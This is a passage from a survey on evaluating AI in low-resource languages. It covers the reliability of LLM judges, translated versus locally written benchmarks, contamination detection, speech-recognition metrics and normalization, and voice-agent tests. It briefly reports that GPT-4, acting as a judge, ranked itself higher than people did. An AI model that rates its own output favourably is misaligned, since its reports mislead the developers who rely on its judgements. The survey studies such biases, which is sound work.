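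The comparison is also stricter than most because it sets the judges against individual people. Judges agree more closely with the average of several people than with one person, because averaging removes some of the noise. On the third criterion, using the average would have raised the judges' correlation from 0.418 to 0.519 and put them above the human level. Watts and colleagues compared GPT-4 with the combined verdict of three people, so their figures probably understate how far GPT-4 fell short.

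No comparable study has retested the upward bias that Hada and colleagues found, and the related evidence is mixed. In *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026), Gemini 2.0 Flash and one person scored the same 1,238 answers. They agreed closely on one criterion (weighted kappa 0.83) but very little on two others (kappa about 0.1), where the model's averages were 0.57 and 0.51 and the person's were both 0.05. But *AFRILANGTUTOR* (2026) reports the opposite bias for GPT-5.2. On most criteria, the model scored language lessons in ten African languages lower than native speakers did.

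On the simpler question of whether a model refused a request, *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) and *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026) found high agreement between judges and people in most languages, with exceptions in Telugu and Igbo.

### The circularity argument

Many researchers turn to LLM judges for low-resource languages because human raters are scarce there. The main argument against doing so is that it is circular:

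1. A judge can mark a text down for an error only if it detects the error.
2. A model that has learned from little text in a language will miss many errors in it.
3. The model that wrote the text learned from much the same material, so it tends to make the errors that the judge misses.
4. Scores will therefore be too high where the writing is worst, and a second judge of the same kind will confirm them.

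There is good evidence that language models miss errors when they judge text, and a shortage of training text is only part of the reason. Hada and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether texts would sound right to a native speaker, then shuffled 10% of the words in each text and asked again. GPT-4 did not lower any of its scores for Chinese and Japanese documents written from a short prompt. Both languages have plenty of training text, and their flexible word order may explain some of the result.

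*M-GATE* tested more than 50 models on whether sentences in 30 languages were grammatical. The best model scored 0.36 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the models mostly erred by accepting ungrammatical sentences. However, linguists had picked the sentences that current models found hardest, so the result doesn't show how often a judge would miss ordinary mistakes.

The share of wrong answers accepted also depends on which model is the judge. In low-resource languages, Jev accepted about one in six of the wrong answers that it had correctly rejected in English, while GPT-6.1 accepted about one in fifty. Jev's consistency also varied between languages with similar resources. Its verdicts matched its English ones 96.8% of the time in Albanian and 77.5% in Yorùbá.

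The claim that judge and writer models share errors has only indirect support. Watts and colleagues found that GPT-4 ranked itself 1.4 places higher on average than people ranked it. Mukherjee and colleagues found no such favouritism towards models from a judge's own family. But their judges agreed with one another about as well as people agreed with one another, and agreed less well with people. This suggests that the judges share something that people don't. They may miss the same errors, or apply a different standard for what makes an answer good.

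Adding judges helps only up to a point. When Mukherjee and colleagues averaged the scores of two to five judges, the average moved closer to the human ratings, but each extra judge helped less than the one before. They project that on the two subjective criteria, the average of even an unlimited number of similar judges would stay further from the human ratings than a single person's scores do. On the easier criterion, two judges were enough.

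Agreement between judges is weak evidence that they are right. In *Lumen-bench* (2026), judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed with a kappa of 0.78, but the paper notes that this does not rule out shared errors. A judge's agreement with itself is not enough either. *Toward Cultural Alignment* (2026) used a judge to mark problems in AI-generated stories for five African communities. The judge's markings overlapped heavily between runs (0.78 out of 1), but barely overlapped with those made by people in Hausa (0.08) or isiXhosa (0.07). Some of this gap was to be expected, because the people also agreed with one another much less than the judge agreed with itself.

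The conclusion that scores will be too high is less certain. A judge that understands a language poorly can also reject good text, as GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 did with correct answers. In most of its new errors outside English, Qwen also rejected correct answers. The argument is a good reason to distrust an unchecked judge, but not a way to predict whether the scores will be too high or too low.

One objection is that recognising quality can be easier than producing it, as it often is for people. The Fongbe speakers who seldom write their language could still tell that one system's translations were better than the others'. A model may likewise be able to choose between two answers it could not have written, and GPT-4's better results in pairwise comparison are consistent with this.

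Language models, though, can also do a task well and still judge it badly. Some of the models that did badly on grammar in *M-GATE* were competent translators. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 sometimes accepted wrong answers to maths problems that it could solve when asked separately. In a small test it failed in 14 of 20 cases, but in only 3 of 20 when the prompt included a solution it had worked out beforehand. GPT-6.1's success with multiple-choice answers doesn't support the objection either, since checking an option requires roughly the same knowledge as answering the question.

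A few human ratings may also help correct the judge. Rated examples in the prompt made Claude 3.7 Sonnet a better judge of African-language translations. When Mukherjee and colleagues gave rated examples to three open models judging health answers in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam, the average correlation rose from 0.081 to 0.122. Their best result, 0.184, came from a model that they had also trained on human ratings. Hada and colleagues saw no significant change with up to six examples, though GPT-4 already handled the languages they tested fairly well.

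Rated examples help in some cases, but the health results are still too low for a developer to rely on the scores. The examples also have to come from competent speakers, and the developer needs a separate set of their ratings to check whether the judge has improved.

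## Tests translated from English and tests written locally

In most languages, the easiest way to get test questions is to translate an English test. Choenni, Rajaee and colleagues (2024), in *On the Evaluation Practices in Multilingual NLP*, explain how this became usual. Developers can train a model on plain text in a hundred languages without anyone labelling data, but a test needs questions with known answers. Few languages had any, while English had them for many abilities. Human translation is slow, so researchers could use it for only a few languages. Machine translation saves most of that time.

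### How a right answer becomes wrong

Translation can make a question's answer key wrong. Suppose an English test asks "What do you call your mother's brother?" and the key is A, "Uncle". Hindi has different words for uncles on the mother's and the father's side, so a program that translates each option separately may choose the wrong one.

| Option | English | Likely Hindi translation | What the Hindi word means |
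|---|---|---|---|
| A (key) | Uncle | chāchā | Father's younger brother |
| B | Cousin | chacherā bhāī | Son of father's brother |
| C | Nephew | bhatījā | Brother's son |
| D | Grandfather | dādā | Father's father |

The right word is *māmā*, which isn't among the options. A model that is proficient in Hindi will have no correct answer to choose, while one that translates the Hindi words back into rough English equivalents will choose A and score the point.

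Even a perfect translation can make a test's answer key wrong. In an American test, the answer to "How old must you be to buy beer?" is 21. German shops may sell beer to 16-year-olds, so a model that gives a German user the correct answer, 16, is marked wrong under the original key.

Translationese, the unnatural wording that translated text carries over from its source language, can make a test too easy even when the answer key is still correct. A German or Hindi sentence that follows English patterns can be easier for a model trained mostly on English than one a native speaker would write, so Choenni and colleagues warn that such tests can overstate a model's ability.

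Translated tests also lack anything the English original didn't contain, such as local sayings. Choenni and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model understood "the apple doesn't fall far from the tree" but not its Indonesian counterpart about bamboo shoots and their clump.

Some translation faults are mechanical, such as missing text. *Diagnosing Translated Benchmarks* (Thellmann, Stadler and Färber, 2026) checked EU20, a set of five English tests that an earlier project had translated into 20 European languages with the translation service DeepL. One test, HellaSwag, asks a model to choose the best continuation of a short text. Of its 10,042 questions, 327 (3.26%) had an empty answer option in at least one language. The effect on any one language was smaller, since only about 0.5% of all the translated questions had missing text. The researchers could find and retranslate these questions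 without knowing the languages.

Mistranslations are harder to find automatically. Thellmann and colleagues scored the translations with a version of xCOMET that doesn't need a reference translation. Median scores were 0.97 to 0.98 for ARC, a test of school science, but only 0.42 to 0.65 for HellaSwag. Longer texts tended to get lower scores, and HellaSwag's are about four times as long as ARC's, so length may explain part of the gap. German, Danish and Swedish had the highest typical scores (about 0.87) and Latvian the lowest (0.75). Without ratings from Latvian speakers, it is unclear whether the Latvian translations were worse or xCOMET gives lower scores to equally good translations in Latvian.

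### Breadth against cultural fit

Uppadhyay and colleagues audited 51 benchmarks, counting each language version of a dataset separately. Of these versions, 56% were translated from English, 36% were written in the language itself and 8% were partly adapted. When each dataset is counted only once, 35% are translated and 53% are original. The shares differ because translated datasets cover more languages, roughly 16 each compared with 7 for original ones. *The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks* also counted each benchmark once and found that 61.4% involved no translation.

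Tests for the languages with the least data depend most on translation. In class 0, the lowest-resource class, about 20% of instances were written in the language rather than translated, compared with about 40% in class 5. But nearly 30% of class 0 instances test translation itself and have to contain translated text, so the gap partly reflects which abilities researchers chose to test.

Uppadhyay and colleagues find that the datasets with the most languages are the most likely to be translations and the least likely to reflect local life, while those with the best cultural fit cover few languages. Local authorship doesn't guarantee cultural fit, since a native speaker can write trivia questions from Wikipedia that have nothing to do with the region. A translator can replace foreign names, foods and laws with local ones, but this takes someone with local knowledge for every language and loses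 much of the saving from translation. Only 8 of the 51 benchmarks report the annotators' backgrounds, so readers often can't check who did the work.

OpenAI's *Introducing IndQA* (2025) describes a test with less breadth but a closer cultural fit. OpenAI worked with 261 experts in India, including journalists, linguists and a chess grandmaster, who wrote 2,278 questions in 12 languages on ten subjects, such as food, law and literature. One of the languages is Hinglish, the mixture of Hindi and English that many people type. For each question, the experts also wrote an English translation, an ideal answer and a list of grading criteria, and other experts reviewed the result.

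A language model marks which criteria each answer meets. If a question has criteria worth 5, 3 and 2 points, an answer that meets the first and last scores 7 out of 10. The announcement doesn't report how often this grader agrees with the experts. Earlier tests found that LLM judges agreed less well with people on cultural questions in Indian languages, although detailed criteria should make grading easier.

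OpenAI tried the questions on its strongest models of the time, GPT-4o, o3, GPT-4.5 and, in part, GPT-5, and kept only the questions that most of these models failed. It acknowledges that this could put its own models at a disadvantage against competitors. The selection also removed the easier questions, so a low score doesn't show how often a model fails on what Indian users ordinarily ask.

OpenAI also warns against using IndQA to compare languages, because each language has different questions. A model might score higher in Tamil than in Odia only because the Tamil questions were easier. OpenAI intends the test mainly for tracking the progress of related models over time.

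### How cultural content affects rankings

Many developers report scores on translations of MMLU, an English test with about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. In *Global MMLU*, Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2024) worked with 200 annotators to check whether 50 questions from each subject required knowledge of a particular culture, region or dialect. They found that 28% did. Of the questions that required regional knowledge, 84.9% concerned North America or Europe. African culture accounted for 1.1% of the cultural labels. One subject, on moral judgments, includes an instruction to apply the moral standards of the United States.

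The researchers then released Global MMLU, which covers 42 languages including English. People translated or corrected at least some of the questions in 25 of the other languages, and the remaining 16 versions are entirely machine-translated. The researchers ranked 14 models from 2024 on the culture-dependent questions and again on the neutral ones, then compared each ranking with the one for all 2,850 annotated questions. The table shows averages across languages.

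| Questions | Number | Models that changed rank, out of 14 | Places moved, all models together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culture-dependent | 792 | 5.7 | 7.3 |
| Neutral | 2,058 | 3.4 | 3.7 |

Rankings changed more on the culture-dependent questions, but a model that moved usually moved only about one place.

Culture may not be the main reason for the difference. The neutral questions make up 72% of the full set, so their ranking is bound to resemble the overall one, while the ranking on the 792 culture-dependent questions is more exposed to chance. The two groups also cover different subjects. Humanities supply 56% of the culture-dependent questions, while science and mathematics supply only 3% of them, compared with 45% of the neutral questions. A model that is strong in mathematics would therefore rank lower on the culture-dependent questions even if culture made no difference.

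Singh and colleagues also made a smaller version with 200 questions of each kind, which removes the difference in size. They report that results still varied more on the culture-dependent half. But in their published rankings for Arabic, Chinese and German, at least as many models changed rank on the neutral half. The evidence that MMLU is full of American content is therefore much stronger than the evidence that this content determines which model scores higher.

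*The Bitter Lesson* compared tests with people's preferences instead. It ranked 30 models on each test and calculated the Spearman correlation between that ranking and the models' ranking on Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote on which of two answers is better.

| Test | Origin | Chinese | Other languages tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMMLU | Chinese examinations | 0.68 | – |
| MMLU | Machine translation | 0.47 | 0.30 to 0.40 |
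| Global MMLU | Translation, partly by people | 0.49 | 0.33 to 0.42 |
| ARC (science) | Machine translation | 0.82 | 0.74 to 0.80 |
| MGSM (mathematics) | Translation | 0.86 | 0.71 to 0.85 |
| XQuAD (questions about a passage) | Translation | 0.11 | 0.15 to 0.30 |

(The other languages are French, German, Spanish and Russian. XQuAD has no French result.)

The Chinese examinations matched people's preferences better than translated MMLU, and *The Bitter Lesson* concludes that translation is not enough. But this comparison covers only one language. With 30 models, the 95% confidence interval around the 0.68 correlation runs from about 0.4 to 0.84. CMMLU also asks different questions from MMLU, so the gap can't be attributed to translation alone.

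A test's subject seems to matter more than translation. The translated science and mathematics tests agreed with people better than the Chinese examinations did. Human translation and correction made little difference, since Global MMLU's correlations were at most 0.03 above those of machine-translated MMLU. A low correlation is not always a fault, because Arena users may vote for a clear and friendly answer, while a test of medical knowledge should reward a correct one.

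### When machine translation is good enough

The study by Rajaee, Choenni and colleagues, published at WMT in 2025, is the broadest test of machine-translated benchmarks. According to its 2024 draft, the researchers used NLLB, an open translation model, to translate four tests into 198 languages, and ran three families of language models on them. Each test asks a model to choose between two or three answers, for example to decide whether one sentence follows from another or which ending fits a story.

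Where human translations existed, models scored almost the same on them as on the machine translations. Choenni and colleagues therefore consider machine translation a reliable way to estimate how well a model's abilities carry over to many languages. But the original tests cover only 7 to 15 languages each, so the researchers could not compare the two in most of the 198 languages. They also left out languages written in scripts that were not in a model's training data.

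The tasks also did not require a precise translation. A model can often choose the right ending of a story from a clumsy translation, as long as it keeps the main events clear. The result therefore gives weaker support for machine-translating a test in which the exact wording matters, such as one on dosage instructions for a medicine.

The usual selections of languages overstated performance in low-resource languages by up to 7% in the draft and up to four points in the published version. Models also beat random guessing in languages missing from their training data, but a much simpler neural network without large-scale multilingual training did about as well. Beating chance is therefore little evidence that a large model has learned anything useful about a language.

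On Global MMLU's culture-dependent questions in Yorùbá, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did much better on the machine-translated version than on the human-translated one. Singh and colleagues suggest that these models had learned Yorùbá largely from machine-translated text. If so, a machine-translated test would overstate how well they understand what Yorùbá speakers write. Both models date from 2024, and current ones may behave differently.

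Better translation methods can reduce some of these problems. *Recovered in Translation* (2026) describes a method that produces multiple candidate translations and ranks them against one another over several rounds. In several languages with a moderate amount of data, this method produced better translations of popular tests than the existing ones, and evaluation results were more accurate.

### Contamination across languages

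A contaminated model may have memorized the answers, and translation makes this harder to detect. If a model has learned an English question and its answer, it may also do better on the Swahili version, but a search for the Swahili wording in the training data would find nothing. Uppadhyay and colleagues cite experiments in which contamination crossed languages in this way. One leaked English test could therefore inflate scores in every language it has been translated into.

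The audit applied two detection methods to seven open models, none of them among today's leading systems.

STAMP tests for contamination by measuring whether performance drops when the wording changes. A large Qwen model writes nine paraphrases of each test item. If the tested model does significantly better on the original wording than on the paraphrases (p < 0.05), STAMP flags it as contaminated in that language.

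The Data Contamination Quiz (DCQ) tests whether a model can recognize the original wording of a test item. GPT-4.1 makes four copies of the item, replacing words with synonyms, and the tested model has to pick the original from the five versions. Random guessing would succeed 20% of the time. The audit reports each model's best rate across the positions in which the original appeared, so the figures are somewhat too high.

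| Test | STAMP: model-language pairs flagged | DCQ: originals recognised |
|---|---|---|
| PAWS-X (paraphrases) | 67.9% | 32.6% |
| MGSM (mathematics) | 45.5% | 30.9% |
| AfriMGSM (mathematics, African languages) | 21.0% | 18.4% |
| IndicParam (knowledge, Indian languages) | 4.3% | 14.7% |
| MMMLU (translated MMLU) | 2.0% | 19.6% |
| Global MMLU | 1.7% | 17.5% |
| FLORES (translation) | 1.2% | – |
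| INCLUDE (local examinations) | 1.0% | 18.8% |
| MILU (knowledge, Indian languages) | 0.0% | 21.7% |
| Expected with no contamination | about 5% | 20% |

Both methods point to contamination of PAWS-X and MGSM, which date from 2019 and 2022. Their results differ on AfriMGSM, where STAMP flagged a fifth of the pairs but recognition was below chance. For FLORES, earlier studies using other methods found contamination in all seven models they examined, while STAMP flagged almost none in the audit.

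The low figures are weak evidence that the newer tests are uncontaminated. At a threshold of p < 0.05, a well-calibrated method should flag about 5% of uncontaminated pairs by chance, so rates of 0% to 2% suggest that STAMP is conservative and may miss real cases. Timing also explains some of the result, because six of the seven models came out before IndicParam and could have learned its questions only from earlier sources.

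In low-resource languages, a low reading may come from the method itself. STAMP depends on how well Qwen paraphrases. Poor paraphrases add noise that can hide a real effect, and if they are harder to understand than the originals, they can create a false one. DCQ depends on altered copies written by GPT-4.1. On the audit's measure, these copies differed from the originals by 48.1% for Global MMLU in English but by only 5.8% for AfriMGSM in Amharic. A model can hardly pick out the original from nearly identical copies, even if it has memorised the text. Uppadhyay and colleagues consider eight of the 85 dataset-language combinations close to unsolvable for this reason.

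This makes the gap between English and other languages hard to interpret. On AfriMGSM, models recognised 45.7% of the English originals but 15.3% of the versions in other languages. The English questions may have leaked more widely, or the quiz may work better in English.

DCQ results also depend on the name of the test, which appears in the prompt. When the audit gave models the same 100 English questions under the names AfriMGSM and MGSM, recognition changed by 9.7 percentage points on average, and by 23 points for one model. Differences of a few points between languages or models therefore mean little.

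A low contamination reading on an Amharic test is not enough to show that the test is clean. It would help to check the English original too, because the detection methods work better in English and a leak of the original could carry over to the translation.

### The case for translated tests

The best argument for translating tests is that it allows comparison between languages. If a model does worse on a Kannada examination than on a Tamil one, the Kannada examination may be harder. If both tests are translations of the same questions, differences in content can't explain the gap. The remaining possible explanations are the model's ability in each language, the quality of the translations and any contamination.

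Thellmann and colleagues make this case for EU20. Europe has good locally written tests in languages such as Norwegian, Polish and Greek, but their tasks and construction differ, so comparing their scores can't identify a model's weakest language.

Identical questions also make errors easier to find, because a Latvian speaker can limit the check to questions that most models answer correctly in English but get wrong in Latvian. This would catch many wrong answer keys, but it would miss questions like the Hindi one about the uncle, which a model can get "right" because the translation is bad.

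Mathematics and science questions are the best candidates for translation, since their answers seldom depend on where the reader lives. Translation can't supply local knowledge that the original test lacks. For example, a developer building a chatbot about Kenyan health insurance needs questions on that subject, and no American test contains them. The developer could use translated mathematics questions to compare the chatbot's performance in Swahili and English, and locally written questions to check its insurance advice. The developer should report the two scores separately, because a good average could hide bad insurance advice.

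## Scoring speech, including languages that are seldom written

If people can phone the Kenyan insurance chatbot instead of typing, it needs a program that turns speech into text and another that turns text into speech. Speech recognition metrics compare the program's transcript with one written by a person. The comparison is harder when a language has no agreed spelling or is rarely written.

### Counting wrong words and letters

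The usual metric is word error rate (WER). Cettolo, Gaido and colleagues (2025), in *How to Evaluate Speech Translation with Source-Aware Neural MT Metrics*, define it as the smallest number of word changes that would turn the program's transcript into the reference, divided by the number of words in the reference:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

S is the number of wrong words, D the number of missing words, I the number of extra words and N the length of the reference. Character error rate (CER) is the same calculation with letters and spaces counted instead of words.

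Suppose a caller says "the nurse will call you tomorrow" and the program writes "the nurse will call tomorow". One of the six words is missing and one is wrong, so the WER is 2/6, or 33%. Five of the 32 characters are missing, four for "you" and its space and one for the "r" in "tomorrow", so the CER is 5/32, or 16%.

A single mistake raises the word error rate (WER) more in languages that put a lot of meaning into one word. "This is an example" takes four words in English and two in Malayalam, a language of southern India. One wrong letter therefore produces a WER of 25% in English and 50% in Malayalam, while the character error rate (CER) is about 6% in both.

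The next table shows three more cases in which the two metrics differ.

| Case | Reference | Program's transcript | WER | CER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili "I love you", with one word split into three | ninakupenda | nina ku penda | 300% | 18% |
| Swiss German "I have no time", with another common spelling | ich han kei Ziit | ich han kei Zyt | 25% | 13% |
| Hindi with two English words, written in Hindi script | मुझे कल का appointment cancel करना है | मुझे कल का अपॉइंटमेंट कैंसल करना है | 29% | 46% |

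The Swahili WER is above 100% because the reference has one word and the transcript has one wrong word and two extra ones. In the Swiss German and Hindi examples, the program recognized all the speech correctly, but both metrics still count errors.

*Advocating Character Error Rate for Multilingual ASR Evaluation* (2024) argues for using CER to test automatic speech recognition (ASR) across many languages. CER works better when the main problem is where words begin and end, but the Hindi example scores worse on it because every letter of "appointment" and "cancel" counts as wrong. A fairer test would accept either script, or compare the transcript with several references and use the closest. Both methods need people who know which variants speakers accept.

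Tests of speech that mixes languages exist for only a few combinations. The software company ServiceNow built one from office conversations on topics such as password resets and payroll. According to tokenfeed's *voice ai finally meets the half of humanity that speaks two languages*, it covers Spanish, German and two varieties of French, each mixed with English, so it doesn't measure how well systems understand Hindi mixed with English.

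### Cleaning up text before scoring

Researchers usually clean up both texts before comparing them, so that a missing comma doesn't count as a wrong word. This step is called text normalization. OpenAI's routine for English, published with its speech recognition model Whisper, also expands contractions and currency symbols.

Numbers are harder to score because a person may write "twenty-three" where the program writes "23", and a routine then has to convert one into the other. *The Hidden Cost of Digits* (2026) compares English with Polish, where number words change their endings with the grammar of the sentence. The Polish for "2" can be *dwa*, *dwie* or *dwóch*, among other forms, so the routine must work out which one the speaker used.

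Each language and script needs its own rules, and *Advocating Character Error Rate for Multilingual ASR Evaluation* describes this as prohibitively difficult for hundreds of languages. Researchers therefore often skip the step or apply one simple rule to every language. For languages other than English, Whisper's rule substitutes spaces for punctuation and for all characters that Unicode, the standard for encoding text, classes as marks.

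Manohar, Pillai and Sherly (2024), in *What is lost in Normalization?*, show how this affects Indian scripts. In these scripts, a consonant letter normally includes the vowel "a", and the writer adds a sign to change it. Unicode classes these signs as marks, so the routine deletes them and leaves gaps in the words. Finnish is unaffected because the routine first merges the letter "a" and its two dots into the single letter "ä".

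The Malayalam for "This is an example" is roughly *itoru udaharanaman*. The clean-up turns it into *ita ra uda haranama na*, five fragments instead of two words. If the program gets one vowel sign wrong, the WER should be 50%, but the clean-up deletes the sign from both texts and the WER falls to zero. If the program gets one consonant wrong, the WER falls from 50% to 20%, because the reference is now counted as five words.

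Manohar and colleagues measured the effect with a small version of Whisper on FLEURS, a set of recordings of people reading sentences aloud. They also tested versions given extra training in each language.

| Language | WER before clean-up, original model | Fall in WER, original model | Fall in WER, after extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | – | 5.1 points | 4.5 points |
| Finnish | – | 3.2 points | 3.2 points |
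| Hindi | 86.9% | 21.9 points | 10.7 points |
| Tamil | 93.3% | 41.5 points | 21.3 points |
| Malayalam | 287.4% | 152.2 points | 34.1 points |

(A dash means that the paper's text gives no figure.)

Some of the fall is legitimate, because the routine also removes punctuation. Without that step, a missing full stop makes the last word of a sentence count as wrong, which raises the WER more in Malayalam because it has fewer words per sentence. The researchers didn't compare the routine with one that removes only punctuation, so they can't say how much of the 34-point fall is false. But the routine does delete vowels, and the languages whose text it damaged most had the largest falls.

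The model in this experiment is long out of date, but developers still use the routine. Meta used it to evaluate its MMS and Seamless models, AssemblyAI used it for Conformer-1, and Hugging Face built it into its widely used software library. In September 2026, *The Hidden Cost of Digits* reported that the Open ASR Leaderboard and NVIDIA's multilingual evaluations were still based on Whisper's normalization. This probably does little harm in European languages. But readers can't judge a low WER in Hindi or Tamil without knowing how the developer cleaned the text, and it isn't comparable with a WER in Finnish.

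### Recognition in 1,600 languages

Meta's *Omnilingual ASR* (2025) describes a speech recognition system for more than 1,600 languages, including over 500 that no earlier system had covered. Speakers of other languages can add their own with a few recordings. The training data combined public collections with recordings that Meta obtained through paid local partners.

Meta reported a CER below 10% in 78% of these languages. In tests by Cettolo and colleagues, a recogniser of Bemba, a language of Zambia, had a CER of 9.8% and a WER of 31.6%. A language can therefore meet Meta's threshold even when nearly one word in three counts as wrong. Cettolo and colleagues attribute the high WER mainly to misplaced word breaks, so many of these words may still be readable. However, a clinic that searches transcripts for the name of a medicine could miss it.

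Error rates also depend on the kind of speech being tested. In FLEURS, people read aloud sentences translated from English. For many small languages, the longest recordings with matching text are readings of the New Testament, which Meta used for more than 1,000 languages in its earlier MMS system. People read scripture slowly, in formal language and usually without background noise. Error rates on such recordings are likely to be lower than for a worried parent speaking on a bad phone line.

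A recogniser may therefore cover languages that tests do not. Omnilingual ASR handles about seven times as many languages as Uppadhyay and colleagues found in their audit of benchmarks for all tasks. For the 500 newly covered languages, there is also no earlier system against which to judge its error rate.

### Rating a synthetic voice

Synthetic speech has no single correct version, so researchers ask people to rate it. Each listener scores a recording from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent), and the average of their scores is the mean opinion score (MOS).

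Listeners rate a synthetic voice partly by comparison with the other recordings in the same session, so its score can fall when the other recordings are better. For the same reason, a mean opinion score (MOS) of 4.0 may not represent the same quality in Yorùbá as in English. Listeners are usually asked how natural the voice sounds, but a natural-sounding voice can still get words wrong, such as the dose of a medicine. To check the words, researchers often run a speech recogniser on the synthetic speech and calculate the word error rate (WER). This requires a reliable recogniser in that language.

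Because listening tests are slow, developers also use neural networks trained to predict listeners' ratings. UTMOS, from the University of Tokyo, is a common one. These predictors resemble COMET, except that the encoder processes sound. They share COMET's weakness, since most of their training ratings come from a few languages.

The VoiceMOS Challenge, a contest for such predictors, tested this in 2023. Teams had to predict listeners' ratings of synthetic French without training on any ratings from that listening test. The organisers were surprised that ratings were much easier to predict for one set of French recordings than for the other. A predictor that works well on one set of voices may therefore do worse on another, even in the same language.

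French is also a fairly easy case because it has plenty of recorded speech and no lexical tones. English ratings don't train a predictor to recognize that a wrong tone can change the meaning of a Fongbe word, so it could give a high score to a smooth voice that says the wrong word. Only a listening test with Fongbe speakers could show how often this happens.

### Translating into a language without standard writing

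Speech translation is hardest to score when the output is speech in a language that people seldom write. Meta faced this problem in 2022 with a system that translated between English and Hokkien, a Chinese language spoken in Taiwan and elsewhere. Hokkien has no widely used standard writing system, so there was no ordinary text to compare.

Meta's researchers trained a speech recogniser to transcribe Hokkien into Tâi-lô, a romanized script that records the sound and tone of each syllable. They ran it on the translation system's spoken output and calculated BLEU on syllables instead of words. The score therefore reflects mistakes by both the translator and the recogniser.

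Recognition errors can change the ranking of two systems when the recogniser handles one voice worse than the other. Suppose system A gets 95% of syllables right and system B gets 90%, and the recogniser correctly transcribes 85% of the syllables that were right. A then scores 81% and B 77%, so both look worse than they are but the order is correct. Now suppose A has a slightly muffled voice, and the recogniser correctly transcribes only 75% of the syllables it got right. A's score drops to 71%, below B's, although A is the better translator. A recogniser can also make a system look better than it is, by using context to transcribe the intended syllable when the voice mispronounced it.

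BLASER, another metric from Meta, scores speech translation without a transcript. An encoder turns the source speech, the translated speech and the reference into vectors in one shared space, where recordings with similar meanings should lie close together whatever their language. The score depends on how close the translation's vector is to the other two. This suits unwritten languages, but only if the encoder was trained on enough recordings of them. A metric that compares meanings may also fail to penalize a poor accent or the wrong level of politeness.

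BLASER 2.0, a later version, can also score written translations of speech. Cettolo and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which xCOMET and MetricX, which need a written source, often agreed with human ratings better than BLASER 2.0 did. That result favours text metrics when a good transcript exists, but it doesn't solve the Hokkien problem, because a speech recogniser would first have to transcribe the output.

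### The Bemba experiment

Translation from a seldom-written language into English is easier to score, since the output and the reference are both English text. But COMET and MetricX also use the source sentence, and here the source is a recording. Cettolo and colleagues tested two substitutes for a human transcript: an automatic transcript of the recording, and a back-translation, which is a machine translation of the English reference into the source language.

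They began with 79 language pairs, nearly all between European languages or from English. They calculated the Pearson correlation between a metric's scores with each substitute and its scores with a human transcript. When the recogniser's WER was 20% or lower, the automatic transcript was the better substitute in 87% of comparisons. Above 20%, the back-translation was better in 86%.

The 20% threshold is based on narrow evidence. Of the 200 comparisons above it, 182 come from speeches in the European Parliament. The other 18, from TED talks, all favoured the automatic transcript. When the researchers repeated the experiment with automatically divided recordings, the TED talks did follow the rule.

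Cettolo and colleagues then turned to Bemba, which has more than 10 million speakers and which neither metric explicitly covers. They scored three systems that translate spoken Bemba into English. The table shows the MetricX results for one of them, a prototype the researchers assembled from existing models. MetricX scores run from 0 to 25, and lower is better.

| Source text given to MetricX | WER | Correlation with the scores from a human transcript | Average score |
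|---|---|---|---|
| Human transcript | – | 1 | 8.4 |
| Transcript by a recogniser adapted to Bemba | 31.6% | 0.966 | 8.4 |
| Transcript by Meta's general MMS recogniser | 73.4% | 0.798 | 13.7 |
| Better back-translation | – | 0.929 | 8.5 |
| Weaker back-translation | – | 0.915 | 8.2 |
| Human transcripts of the wrong sentences | – | 0.774 | 10.7 |

The adapted recogniser was the best substitute even though its WER was well above 20%. This conflicts with Cettolo and colleagues' earlier results, although they consider the two sets of results fully consistent. A likely reason is that misplaced word breaks raise the WER without making the transcript much less useful to MetricX. The back-translations into Bemba were also poor, which made them easier to beat. For languages like Bemba, a WER threshold could therefore lead researchers to reject a good transcript.

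The general recogniser distorted the scores more than its correlation suggests. It moved the average from 8.4 to 13.7, a larger shift than transcripts of entirely different sentences caused. If the pass mark were 10, the same translations would pass or fail depending on the recogniser.

Rankings were much more stable. MetricX ranked the three systems in the same order with every source text, including the wrong sentences, so the order must come largely from comparing the output with the English reference. COMET hardly used the source. Even with the wrong sentences as the source, its scores had a correlation of 0.988 with the standard scores. The two metrics ranked the top two systems in opposite orders.

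A more basic limit is that no Bemba speaker rated these translations, so the experiment shows that an automatic transcript can replace a human one without changing the score much, but not that the score is right. Cettolo and colleagues compared the metrics with human ratings on 304 other translations, involving English, German, Spanish, Italian and Chinese. MetricX's correlation with those ratings was 0.586 with an automatic transcript and 0.567 with a human one.

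Researchers should also avoid scoring a system with transcripts from its own recogniser. If the recogniser transcribes "fifteen" as "fifty" and the system translates "fifty", the translation matches the faulty transcript. Cettolo and colleagues suspect that this inflates scores. They generally found that scores based on a system's own transcripts correlated less well with scores based on human transcripts.

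### Scoring a whole phone call

Separate scores for recognition, translation and voice don't show whether a caller gets what they called for. *EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026) uses complete simulated conversations to test voice agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by talking. For example, a caller might want to change a flight, and the agent has to find the booking and change it.

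ServiceNow published a multilingual version of its EVA-Bench benchmark on December 2, 2026 (Bogavelli, *EVA-Bench Goes Multilingual*, 2026). This version has 213 scenarios about airlines, IT support and human resources in medical organisations. According to Le Fil IA's *EVA-Bench devient multilingue* (2026), a machine-written summary, the developers adapted the scenarios to nine languages while keeping the tasks and business rules the same.

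All six systems did worse outside English. Accuracy fell by an average of 17 points and conversation quality by 11. The average accuracy loss was 6 points in German, 26 in Korean and 35 in Japanese. Of 384 measured differences from English, 153 were significantly negative.

The English ranking didn't carry over either. The table shows three of the systems.

| System | Accuracy in English | Accuracy in Japanese |
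|---|---|---|
| Cartesia Managed Agents | 0.86 | 0.32 |
| ElevenAgents | 0.79 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking (Low) | – | 0.50 |

(Le Fil IA gives no English figure for Gemini.)

A company that chose Cartesia for its English results would have bought a system that failed two-thirds of the Japanese scenarios, when a better one was available. Japanese and Korean are among the languages with the most data, so a shortage of training text is unlikely to be the main cause.

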